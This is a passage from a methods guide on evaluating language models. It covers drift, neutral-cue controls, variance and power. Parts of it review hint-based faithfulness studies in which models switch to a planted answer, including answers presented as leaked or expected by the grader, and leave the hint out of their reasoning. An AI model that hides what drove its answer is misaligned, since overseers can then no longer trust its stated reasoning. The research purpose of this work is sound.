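The log should keep the raw output of every run, including failures. When Zhang and colleagues sent many requests at once through Claude Code, the service began to reject them for exceeding its limits, and their program recorded each rejection as a decision not to reply. On two communities the error rate reached 82%. They noticed, slowed down, and brought it below 2%. If they had saved only the final label, these errors would have looked like the model's decisions not to reply.

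Saving the raw outputs also lets the user wait until the end to score all 2,000 answers, in mixed order and over a short period. A change in the judge is then less likely to affect one model's scores more than the other's. The user still needs to pin the judge, though even a pinned judge can score the same answer differently from one reading to the next.

### Running the arms side by side

Pinning a model version doesn't stop the provider from updating its servers, so the user also has to order the runs so that an update affects both arms about equally. Suppose a user runs the same model with and without a warning about false sources to test whether the warning helps. The warning has no effect, but a server change halfway through the study raises the rate of made-up references from 12% to 18% (invented figures). If all the runs without the warning come first, the warning will appear to raise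 the rate by six percentage points. If the user alternates between the arms, both will have a rate of about 15%, and the false effect will disappear.

Alternating runs gives less protection when comparing Model A with Model B, because their providers make changes at different times. If only B's servers change, only B's score will change, however carefully the user alternates the runs. Alternating still ensures that both scores cover the same weeks, and it spreads changes to anything the models share, such as the user's own software or a search tool, evenly across both sets of runs.

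In the running example, the user can put all 200 questions to both models once before starting the second of the five runs. Within each run, the user shuffles the questions and flips a coin to decide which model answers first. Each run then compares both models on the same questions. If B makes up references in 17% of its answers in the first three runs and 25% in the last two, the user can see roughly when the change happened and rule out different questions as the cause.

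Huang recommends this kind of mixing after being unable to use it in the main study. Thirteen of the 23 model setups in that study took a week or more to test, and the runs went through one question format after another, so a change over time within a setup can't be distinguished from an effect of the format. A similar problem affected a comparison of two ways of reaching Sonnet 4.6, where most of the apparent effect of the software came from the time between the two sets of runs.

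### Anchor sets and a stopping rule

An *anchor set* is a small group of prompts that the user repeats, unchanged, at the start, middle and end of the study. Leftover exploratory questions work well, because the user can inspect the results without looking at the test itself. They should cover several topics, because the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 depended so much on the forum.

Small anchor sets detect only large changes in a rate. With 40 anchor questions asked five times per session and a rate of 17%, chance can shift the score by up to seven points between sessions. The invented gap between A and B is five points, so drift as large as the result itself could go unnoticed. Other measures are more sensitive and require no extra runs, such as the length of the answers, the share that contain any reference, the number of refusals and the amount of reasoning. The change Huang found in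 Sonnet 4.6 would have shown up in 20 runs, because a model that reasons 59% of the time has less than a one in a million chance of never reasoning in 20 runs.

It helps to run the first session twice on the same day, because answers vary between runs even at temperature zero. Comparing the two runs shows how much the answers vary when the model has had little time to change.

The user also has to decide in advance how large a shift in the results would stop the study. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat a shift as drift when it hurts the model they favour and as noise when it helps. The threshold can't be too low, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Comparing the middle and end sessions with the first, for two models and three measures, makes 12 comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

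A reasonable rule might be to pause the study if the provider announces a relevant change, if the model name returned with the answers changes, or if an anchor rate moves by more than ten points and stays there in a repeat session the next day. If the change is real, the user can report the two periods separately or start again with both models. Rerunning only the model that changed would mean testing the two models at different times, which mixing the runs was meant to prevent.

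### What a later rerun can miss

Pereira and Garcia (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, had to check for drift after the runs were finished. They tested whether GPT-5.4 writes better code when the prompt describes a quality requirement in detail rather than in one line. They ran the one-line prompts in April and May 2026 and the detailed ones in June. Both batches used the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but a change on the servers between them could be mistaken for an effect of the extra detail.

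In August, Pereira and Garcia reran one of the one-line prompts on all 164 programming tasks. The model solved 92% of them, compared with 93% in the spring. One task went from fail to pass and three went from pass to fail. The 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of one, which is good evidence against a large and lasting change in how often this prompt produces working code.

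The rerun provides little evidence about the rest of the study. It covered only one of ten wordings and one of four types of requirement, performance. It checked whether the code worked, while the study's main finding is that detailed requirements made the code more readable. It also took place in August, so it would have missed a change that affected the June runs but was gone by August.

The only check from June itself is less reassuring. Pereira and Garcia reran 30 tasks for the same type of requirement, many of them chosen because they had failed before, and the share solved rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Some rise is likely with tasks chosen this way, because of regression to the mean. But the figures imply that at least four of the 11 earlier failures passed in June, whereas only one did in August. These numbers are too small to show that the model was different in June, but they are a reason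 not to treat the August result as conclusive. Running the arms side by side would have avoided this uncertainty.

### Hosted or local, frozen or current

Venugopal and colleagues suggest open-weight models for work that needs long-term stability. Anyone can download and keep the weights of such a model, so no provider can change or retire that copy. The user still has to keep the software and hardware that run it the same. Zhang and colleagues list the serving program and its version, the number format, the random seed and the type of chip for their open models. For one model, they also list the exact revision of the weights.

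Running a model locally requires computing equipment and narrows the choice of models. An open model is also a poor substitute when the user wants to know about a particular hosted one. In another of their experiments, all five setups with closed models declined more often when they could read the challenge than when they knew only that somebody had replied, but none of the four open models did. The open models were also much smaller, so openness may not be the cause, but the results for one group would still have been a bad guide to the other. Local weights suit research on a method or a general mechanism, while someone choosing between two hosted products has to test those products.

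The user must also choose between a frozen version and the one people are using now. A snapshot is better when others should be able to check the claim, or when a company will build on that same snapshot. OpenAI recommends a named model over chat-latest for products built on its API. But if the question is what people get when they open a chat app this month, the current version is the right one to test, along with the app's system prompt and search tools. The result then applies to the period of testing, so the report should give the dates. The user in the example may need both, because B's false reference could have come from an app whose settings differ from those of the API. They could run the full test on snapshots and put a random sample of the questions to the apps in the same weeks.

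### When a snapshot is retired

Before starting, the user should check the retirement date of every model in the study, including the judge, and leave time for reruns. If a model will retire too soon, it is better to choose another snapshot at the start than to lose one partway through the study. Any feature that sends failed requests to a different model should be off, so that a retired model causes an error instead of being silently replaced.

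If a model disappears partway through, its successor can't supply the missing answers because it is a different model. Completed passes are still usable. If three of the five are finished, the user has three answers from each model to all 200 questions. The interval will be wider than planned, but the comparison is fair because the retirement date had nothing to do with the results. If the user needs a result for the successor, both arms have to run again. Running the anchor set on the old and new versions while both are available gives an estimate of how much they differ, which helps readers connect the two studies.

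A model sometimes remains available after its official retirement date. OpenAI, for example, may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model. In a Chinese-language version of *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers doing comparative work. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. The surest safeguard is the user's own archive of raw answers. Researchers can't put new questions to a model they can no longer access, but they can rescore its saved answers to correct a mistake or try a better judge.

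## Separating the effect of a cue from the effect of any added text

The user might also suspect that Model B makes up references mainly when someone asks for sources, and test this by adding a *cue* to every question: "Support your answer with at least two references to published work." If made-up references then become more common, the request for sources is only one possible cause. The new prompt is also longer, ends with an instruction instead of a question, and may lead to longer answers with more room for mistakes. The answers also come from fresh runs, which would have differed a little even with the old prompt.

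### Three arms instead of two

To separate these explanations, the user needs a third arm. The first arm gets the bare question, the second adds the cue, and the third instead adds a *neutral cue*, a line that matches the cue in length, place and form but leaves out the content under test. "Write your answer in at least two paragraphs of plain English" would work here, since it has the same number of words and the same tone as the request for references but doesn't mention sources. As an invented example, suppose B makes up references in 17% of its answers to the bare questions, 20% with the neutral cue and 38% with the request for references.

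| Comparison | What the difference estimates | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral cue minus bare question | The effect of adding a line of this kind, whatever it asks for | 3 points |
| Request minus neutral cue | The effect of asking for references | 18 points |
| Request minus bare question | Both effects together | 21 points |

A company deciding whether to add the line to its product should use the 21-point figure, because its customers will get the whole line. The 18-point figure is the right one for a claim about the effect of asking for references. Results in all three arms vary by chance, so each arm needs enough runs to keep chance variation from being mistaken for an effect.

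Naboulsi used this design in his study of made-up citations. With a bare question, 34.3% of answers from post-trained models contained a fabricated citation. The rate was 45.5% when the prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs without mentioning sources, and 73.8% when it asked for at least two academic citations. So about 11 points of the rise came from asking for a longer answer, and the 28 points mentioned earlier (95% interval 26 to 31) came from asking for citations. The two parts were almost equal before he corrected the scoring. Without the length control, the whole rise would have been attributed to the request for citations. In an exploratory pilot on one small commercial model, asking for length had produced slightly more fabrication than asking for citations.

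The control rules out length as the explanation, but not instruction following. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references when asked, and may invent them if it can't look any up. Naboulsi acknowledges that his design can't separate this from the explanation he set out to test, which is that training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Comparing only answers with the same number of citations wouldn't separate them either, because the request raised that number from 0.97 to 1.48 per answer across all the models. Holding it fixed would remove part of the effect under study.

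### When chance looks like influence

In multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a cue that hints at a wrong answer. They then pick out the cases where the cue changed the model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. The result depends on identifying those cases correctly, and a common rule for doing so is flawed.

Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of its runs without a hint, and a hint pointing to C has no effect. The chance that the model picks another option in the run without the hint and C in the run with it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A researcher who counts every switch to C as the hint's influence will therefore wrongly attribute 16% of the answers to the hint. Testing more questions would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

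The model will also move away from C by chance in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of cases. Subtracting these reverse switches gives zero, the right answer. If the hint does raise the share of C to 50%, then 40% of run pairs will move towards C and 10% away from it. The difference of 30 points is the true rise, while the one-way rule would give 40.

For a model that picks C 20% of the time on average, 16% is the worst case because it assumes the model is equally unsure about every question. If the model always picks C on one question in five and never on the others, no answers switch by chance. Real models fall somewhere in between. A temperature of zero makes answers more stable but doesn't make them identical.

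#### A large study with one baseline run

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the one-way rule on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Five of his six hints added text naming a wrong answer, for example as the belief of a Stanford professor or as the model's own choice in a previous conversation. The sixth reordered the options to put the target first, without adding text. Each model answered each bare question once, at temperature zero, and once with each hint, making 41,832 calls in total. Young compared all six hinted answers with the same bare answer. If that bare answer was a fluke and the model would normally have picked the target, all six hints could appear to have worked.

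The study had no neutral hint and no second baseline run, but its published figures allow a rough estimate of how often chance could have produced switches. Without hints, the models answered about 80% of the questions correctly on average. If their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would have picked the target about 7% of the time, and chance could have produced switches in at most about 6% of runs. The reordering hint suggests a lower figure, since it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or 3%, including any caused by the new order. This is only a guide, because moving an option to the top could also make a model less likely to choose it.

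| What the hint claimed | Switches to the target in 5,976 runs | Reasoning mentioned the hint | Share of switches due to chance, if chance caused 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 29% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 12% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 7% |
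| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 6% |

Chance can't explain the effects of the strongest hints, but it matters more for the claim about a previous conversation, which has the fewest switches and the lowest acknowledgement rate. When an answer switches by chance, the hint has no influence for the model to report, so the model's silence about it looks like concealment. If 186 of this hint's 650 switches were due to chance and the reasoning in them never mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. With the same correction, this hint would still have the lowest rate, so Young's ranking of the hints is probably more reliable than his figures.

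Running every bare question a second time would have required 5,976 more calls, an increase of 14%. Scoring that run as if its prompts contained the hint would have measured the false switches directly. A neutral hint, such as "In a previous conversation, you saw this exact question", would have shown how often answers change when the prompt mentions a previous conversation but names no answer. If they changed as often as with the real hint, the mention alone could explain the changes. The wording of the real hint also matters. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 75% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study, and he lists his more explicit wording among the likely reasons.

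#### Repeating only the hinted runs

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests on different grounds. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being misleading about the rest. To test this, they sampled 128 responses to each hinted question and measured how often, among several responses that gave the hinted answer, at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this rate reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 responses but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference.

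A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, so the 90% figure doesn't show that a model usually mentions the hint. The repeated runs also used the hinted question, so they don't show how often the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Reverse switches can't correct for this because Zaman and Srivastava always hinted at an answer that the model had not chosen in the run without the hint, so their design needs repeated runs without the hint.

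### Placebos and swapped labels in practice

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help readers judge a forecast, using two language models as the readers. The models were given predictions of a household's weekly electricity use and estimated how far off each one was. Some prompts included an explanation of the prediction, and others included a placebo, which explained a different week's prediction. Accuracy was 0.450 with no explanation, 0.458 with the placebo and 0.479 with the real explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.90 and 3.95 respectively, so nearly two thirds of the rise in confidence also occurred with the placebo.

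Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident. The placebo makes that plausible, but 60 predictions are too few to rule out some effect of content. The accuracy figures are also unstable. In another experiment with the same task and the same kinds of information, accuracy was 0.417 without an explanation and 0.392 with a real one. Accuracy with a real explanation differed by almost nine points between the two experiments, three times the largest gap between the arms. The placebo, an explanation of the wrong week, also contained figures that didn't fit the prediction, which could mislead a judge or make it suspicious.

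Another approach is to swap two opposite cues. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judge models pairs of texts, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and then exchanged the labels. Both prompts have the same length and format, so length and format can't explain a difference in the choices. One judge, Claude 3 Haiku, chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated shifted choices by up to 74 points. Labels for gender and ethnicity, in the same sentence form, shifted them by no more than eight, so the presence of a label alone doesn't explain the larger shifts.

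Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change after a swap, but their tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first text. The difference is the better measure because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. A simple count of changes would repeat the mistake of the one-way rule. Each test used 100 pairs, so a shift of a few points could be due to chance. A swap also can't show whether the new date helped or the old one hurt, so answering that question requires an arm without labels.

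Labels with no useful content can also affect a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other and added credible-looking badges that carried no information. With a simple judging prompt, almost all the movement in three models' verdicts was towards the badged summary. A high share can come from very little movement. If a badge changed only two verdicts in 1,000, both in its favour, the share would be 100%. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and asked for judgments by set criteria, the shares were 90% to 97%, but the shifts were only 9 to 14 percentage points. They give no uncertainty intervals, so the badge result is a reason to include a placebo rather than an estimate of how much badges matter.

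### Writing a neutral cue

Before freezing the plan, the user can write and check the neutral text in four steps:

1. Match the active cue's length, place, tone and format. If the cue is an 11-word instruction after the question, the neutral text should be one too. A polite suggestion in the system prompt would be a poor match.
2. Write several versions that ask for different harmless things, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.
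3. Search every prompt for words that give the answer away. For references, these include "source", "evidence", "cite" and "scholarly". The search should cover the questions and the system prompt as well, because a standing instruction to cite sources would put the active cue in all three arms.
4. Test the neutral versions on leftover exploratory questions, and ask someone who doesn't know the hypothesis what each line seems to be asking for.

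The test in step 4 should first measure the behaviour that the cue directly requests. If "Write for a scholarly reader" doubles the share of answers that contain any reference, it is a weak version of the active cue, and the user should reject it. Rejecting a neutral line because it produces an inconvenient rate of made-up references would bias the study. A small test that finds no change doesn't prove that a line is neutral, since 20 answers can miss a large effect.

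Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, show how much work this matching can take. To test whether models shared human illusions about time, they asked 14 models which of two events of equal duration felt longer. They generated 10,000 pairs of stories and discarded about a third because rewording had changed the word count too much. The remaining pairs had a median difference of two words. They also measured 15 surface features, and controlling for these changed the models' preferences by at most six percentage points.

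They then checked whether particular words revealed the expected answer. A language model rewrote each story in a smaller, hand-edited set without the words that named or evaluated the feature under test. It also paraphrased each story, as a control for the rewriting itself. The paraphrases mostly gave the same results as the originals. Removing the cue words barely changed three of the five illusions and weakened a fourth, in which unfamiliar tasks seem longer. The fifth, about busy and empty stretches of time, changed the most. An effect that remains after the removal can't come from those words alone. But removing words can also weaken the situation a story is meant to convey, as Bao and Srikumar point out, so an effect that shrinks may still have been real.

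### No text is completely neutral

Someone could object that every sentence in a prompt affects a language model's response. A request for two paragraphs affects length, a request for plain English may discourage academic references, and even a remark about the weather could change how the model interprets the question. If so, subtracting the neutral arm's result only compares the effect of one piece of text with the effect of another.

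There is good evidence that seemingly harmless wording can change how AI agents behave. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of tools, described either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. With the same tools, agents used fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs when these were described as rivals. On a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to about one. Either description could pass for ordinary background information. Without a neutral description in the same tasks, the comparison can't show whether the rival wording narrowed the agents' choices or the service wording broadened them.

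In practice, the user can try several neutral texts to see how much the choice matters. If three versions give rates of 19%, 20% and 21%, and the request for references gives 38% (all figures here are invented), the estimated effect is between 17 and 19 points whichever version the user picks. If the versions instead give 12%, 20% and 33%, the estimate ranges from 5 to 26 points, and the user can't honestly report a single effect of asking for references. Some of the spread will be chance, so the user should compare it with the uncertainty in each rate. Using several versions can't rule out an influence they all share. If every neutral line is an instruction, for instance, the test can't measure the effect of ending a prompt with an instruction. Comparing the neutral lines with the bare question helps by showing how far they move the result as a group.

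### Asking Models A and B for references

In the running example, three arms with 200 questions, two models and five runs per question require 6,000 runs instead of 2,000. Using several versions of the neutral instruction doesn't have to add runs. The user can write five versions and use each for one of the five runs on every question, changing the order from question to question so that no version always comes first. Two more 11-word instructions would be "Write your answer in the same language as the question above" and "Begin your answer with a sentence that restates the question asked." The request for references should also have several wordings, or the result will apply to only one wording.

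Suppose Model A makes up references in 12% of its answers to the bare questions, 14% with a neutral cue and 20% with the request for references (invented figures). Compared with the neutral cue, the request adds 6 points for A and 18 for B, a difference of 12 points. The user has to measure the effect in both models, because the same cue can have opposite effects in different models. In Naboulsi's first set of models, asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the models without post-training, which mostly stopped citing anything. A fourth model without post-training, which he added later, fabricated more when asked.

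The user should also record how many references each answer contains and how many of them are false, since the request may simply lead B to cite more. The gap between the models also depends on the prompt. B is 5 points worse than A on the bare questions and 18 points worse when asked for references. A company whose staff routinely ask for sources should give more weight to the 18-point gap.

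## How many questions and how many runs

The user in the example collects 1,000 answers from each model by asking 200 questions five times. The user could also get 1,000 answers by asking 1,000 questions once, or 20 questions 50 times. With the invented figures below, the standard error of Model A's score would be about 1.0 percentage point with 1,000 questions, 1.8 with 200 and 5.2 with 20. More questions give a more precise score, but someone has to write and check each one, so the user needs to know how much precision an extra question or run adds.

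### Where the uncertainty comes from

The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. The standard error of a score is the square root of the score's variance, which can be worked out in four steps, with rates written as fractions (12% is 0.12):

1. Score a run 1 if it contains a made-up reference and 0 if it doesn't. On a question where the model's rate is p, a single run has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always or never makes up a reference, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it does so half the time.
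2. Averaging R independent runs divides this variance by R. The mean of p(1 − p) over all questions is the *within-item variance*.
3. The rates themselves differ from question to question. Their variance is the *between-item variance*, and asking a question again doesn't change its rate.
4. The two kinds of chance are independent, so their variances add. Averaging over N independently chosen questions divides the total by N.

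This gives the formula:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N

Suppose Model A never makes up a reference on 156 of the 200 questions, and makes one up 55% of the time on each of the other 44. Its overall rate is then about 12%, its between-item variance is 0.052 and its within-item variance is 0.054.

| Questions | Runs per question | Variance of A's score | Standard error |
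|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | (0.052 + 0.054) / 200 | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | (0.052 + 0.011) / 200 | 1.8 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | 0.052 / 200 | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 1 | (0.052 + 0.054) / 400 | 1.6 points |

Doubling the number of questions helps as much as running the original 200 an unlimited number of times, because repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. Another 200 from the same pool could easily include 38 or 50 of the troublesome kind instead of 44, and A's true rate across the new set would then be 10.5% or 13.8%.

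If the user cares only about these 200 questions, the between-item variance drops out of the formula, and the standard error is 1.6 points with one run and 0.7 with five. The formula assumes the questions are independent. The user's questions share topics, so the true standard error for the wider population is probably larger.

Two tests with the same average score can have very different variances. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question than on the logic task, but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

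### How much repetition helps

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated with the same setup. They tested three models, each with two *scaffolds* (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and at two temperatures. They ran each setup ten times on all 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. A two-point gain from testing an old and a new version once each may therefore be due to chance.

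Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, with their median standard deviation of 1.5 points between attempts, a developer needs about 9 attempts per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Having the same chance of detecting a one-point gain takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of attempts needed.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from repeated runs. The researchers gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming practice website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each. Using the formula above, they calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. On average, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. Even with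 five runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three runs to estimate the variances and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

The two groups give different advice mainly because they are estimating different things. Bjarnason and colleagues want to know whether one agent beats another on the same 500 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues mostly want to know how well models perform on new problems. In their data, GPT-4.1 solved about 60% of 99 problems, and the 95% interval is about 4 points wide for those problems but 18 points wide for problems like them. A common shortcut treats all 495 answers as independent and gives an interval nearly 9 points wide, which is too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second.

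The tasks also differ in length. A LeetCode answer is a single program, while repairing software takes many steps, and an early choice can affect every later one. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-item variance of about 0.11, roughly twice the typical value in Zhou and colleagues' study. Temperature may contribute to the difference. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models and warn that repetition could help more at higher temperatures, and Bjarnason and colleagues went up to 1.0. But the software agents varied just as much at a temperature of zero, so task length may matter more.

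In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models five times each on 100 programming tasks written by professional engineers, and reported both kinds of interval. The margins were 0.4 to 1.9 points for run-to-run noise and 3.3 to 5.5 points for the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The margin on that difference from run-to-run noise alone is about 2.4 points, so Opus 5.5 was probably better on these 100 tasks. The interval that allows for the choice of tasks runs from 1.4 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 9.7 in Opus 5.5's, so it's unclear which model is better at such tasks in general.

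Extra runs are more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. When both models answer the same questions, a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang found that on most tests, the remainder of this noise is smaller than the noise from rerunning the models. Zhou and colleagues' limit of 23% applies to a single model's score, so repetition can help the user's comparison of A and B more than that limit suggests.

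### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the within-item variance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it did not reduce the variation between attempts for any of their six combinations. With one of the scaffolds, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across runs at temperature zero. The small rounding differences on servers described earlier can be enough to change the course of a run.

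In one case, two runs of that model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The other continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

Identical answers wouldn't improve the estimate either, as Miller argued in 2024, before either of these studies. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. At the ordinary temperature, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item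 variance triples to 1/4. Averaging five runs at the ordinary temperature would reduce the variance per question to about 0.12, whereas at zero it stays at 0.25 however often the evaluator repeats the test.

Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the average. If the model's chances of being right are spread evenly across questions between one third and 100%, its true score is 67%, but it will score 75% at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a larger change in the other direction. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Anyone who had lowered the temperature to steady the score would have underestimated the model by 11 points.

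### What an average hides

Suppose a model gives a sound answer, with no made-up reference, in 88% of runs. If it has a 12% chance of error on every question, it will answer a given question soundly five times in a row only 53% of the time (0.88^5). If it instead always fails on 12% of the questions and never fails on the rest, it will answer 88% of the questions soundly all five times. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is unreliable on every question or only on some.

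Two measures separate these cases. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds in c of m runs on a question, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Six runs give 15 sets of four, and if five of the six runs succeed, five of those sets contain only successes. So pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, although the average success rate is 83%. pass@4 is 100%, because every set of four contains a success. The evaluator averages these figures over all questions.

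*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. It tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, with six runs per question. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single runs. Their chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on this stricter measure.

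If each run had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their failures are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A user who repeated a question might notice the occasional errors, but an error made every time would look like a confident, consistent answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these rates don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

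The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks in all five runs on only 9 tasks, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 would suit someone who can generate several attempts and test which one works, and GPT-6 Astra someone who needs consistent results.

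pass@k is a poor guide when nobody can tell which attempt is right. A reader who asks Model B one question gets one answer, so the average rate of made-up references describes that reader's risk. pass^k is more relevant to a company that will send similar questions thousands of times. In either case, the user should choose k before seeing the results, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

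### Planning the numbers

#### Run a pilot

The user can start with two or three runs per model on leftover exploratory questions, because a single answer can't show whether a question's rate is 10% or 90%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason.

With two runs per question, the estimated within-item variance is half the share of questions on which the runs disagree. If A's two runs disagree on 10.8% of questions, the estimate is 0.054. With R runs per question, the estimate is the average of r(1 − r) × R/(R − 1) across questions, where r is the share of a question's runs that contain a made-up reference. The estimated between-item variance is the variance of r across questions minus 1/R of the within-item variance. Without this subtraction, chance differences between runs would be counted as real differences between questions.

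These estimates are rough. When Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of their problems to predict how much repetition would help on the other half, the prediction error was often nearly as large as the benefit. The estimates are good enough for choosing between two runs and ten, but not between four and five.

For a comparison, the user also needs to know how much the gap between A and B varies from question to question. The user estimates this with the same method, taking the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' shares, then subtracting each model's within-item variance divided by R.

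#### Choose the smallest difference that matters

The smallest gap the study is designed to detect should depend on the decision at hand. A company might switch models to avoid five extra made-up references per 100 answers, but not to avoid one. The gap seen in the pilot is a bad choice because it comes from few questions and may be large by luck, in which case a main study planned around it would be too small.

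#### Calculate the power

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is:

N = 7.85 × (variance of the true gaps + A's within-item variance / R + B's within-item variance / R) / difference²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose the pilot gives a variance of 0.06 for the gaps and within-item variances of 0.054 for A and 0.070 for B. With five runs, detecting a five-point difference takes 267 questions. The user's 200 questions would give only 68% power, so the study would miss a real five-point difference about a third of the time. A study of that size can reliably detect differences of about 5.8 points or more.

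#### Decide between questions and runs

The cheapest plan depends on the cost of each question and each scored answer. Suppose a question costs $5 to write and check, and getting and scoring one answer from each model costs $0.20 in total with an automated judge, or $2 if a person looks up the references. All figures in the table are invented, and the plan in each row has 80% power to detect a five-point difference.

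| Runs per question | Questions needed | Total cost with an automated judge | Total cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 578 | $3,006 | $4,046 |
| 2 | 384 | $2,074 | $3,456 |
| 3 | 319 | $1,786 | $3,509 |
| 5 | 267 | $1,602 | $4,005 |
| 10 | 228 | $1,596 | $5,700 |

With an automated judge, five to ten runs all cost about the same, while with a human judge, two or three runs are best. Zhou and colleagues give a rule for choosing the number of runs when measuring a single model. The best number is the square root of the product of two ratios: the variance within questions to the variance between questions, and the cost of a question to the cost of a run. On their questions, a second run becomes worthwhile when a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

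If the user can't run enough questions, reporting the smallest difference the study could have detected is better than presenting "no difference" as evidence that the models are equal. The user also needs to account for dependence between questions on the same topic, which usually raises the number required.

#### When only one task matters

Some users care about a single task that they will run many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six combinations of agent and model, 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. With three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Comparing the agents reliably would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and the result would still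 apply only to that task.

Five runs per question are enough for an average over 200 questions, but too few to certify that B is safe on any particular question. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calculates that five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%, and that ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 such runs.

### Stopping when the result looks good

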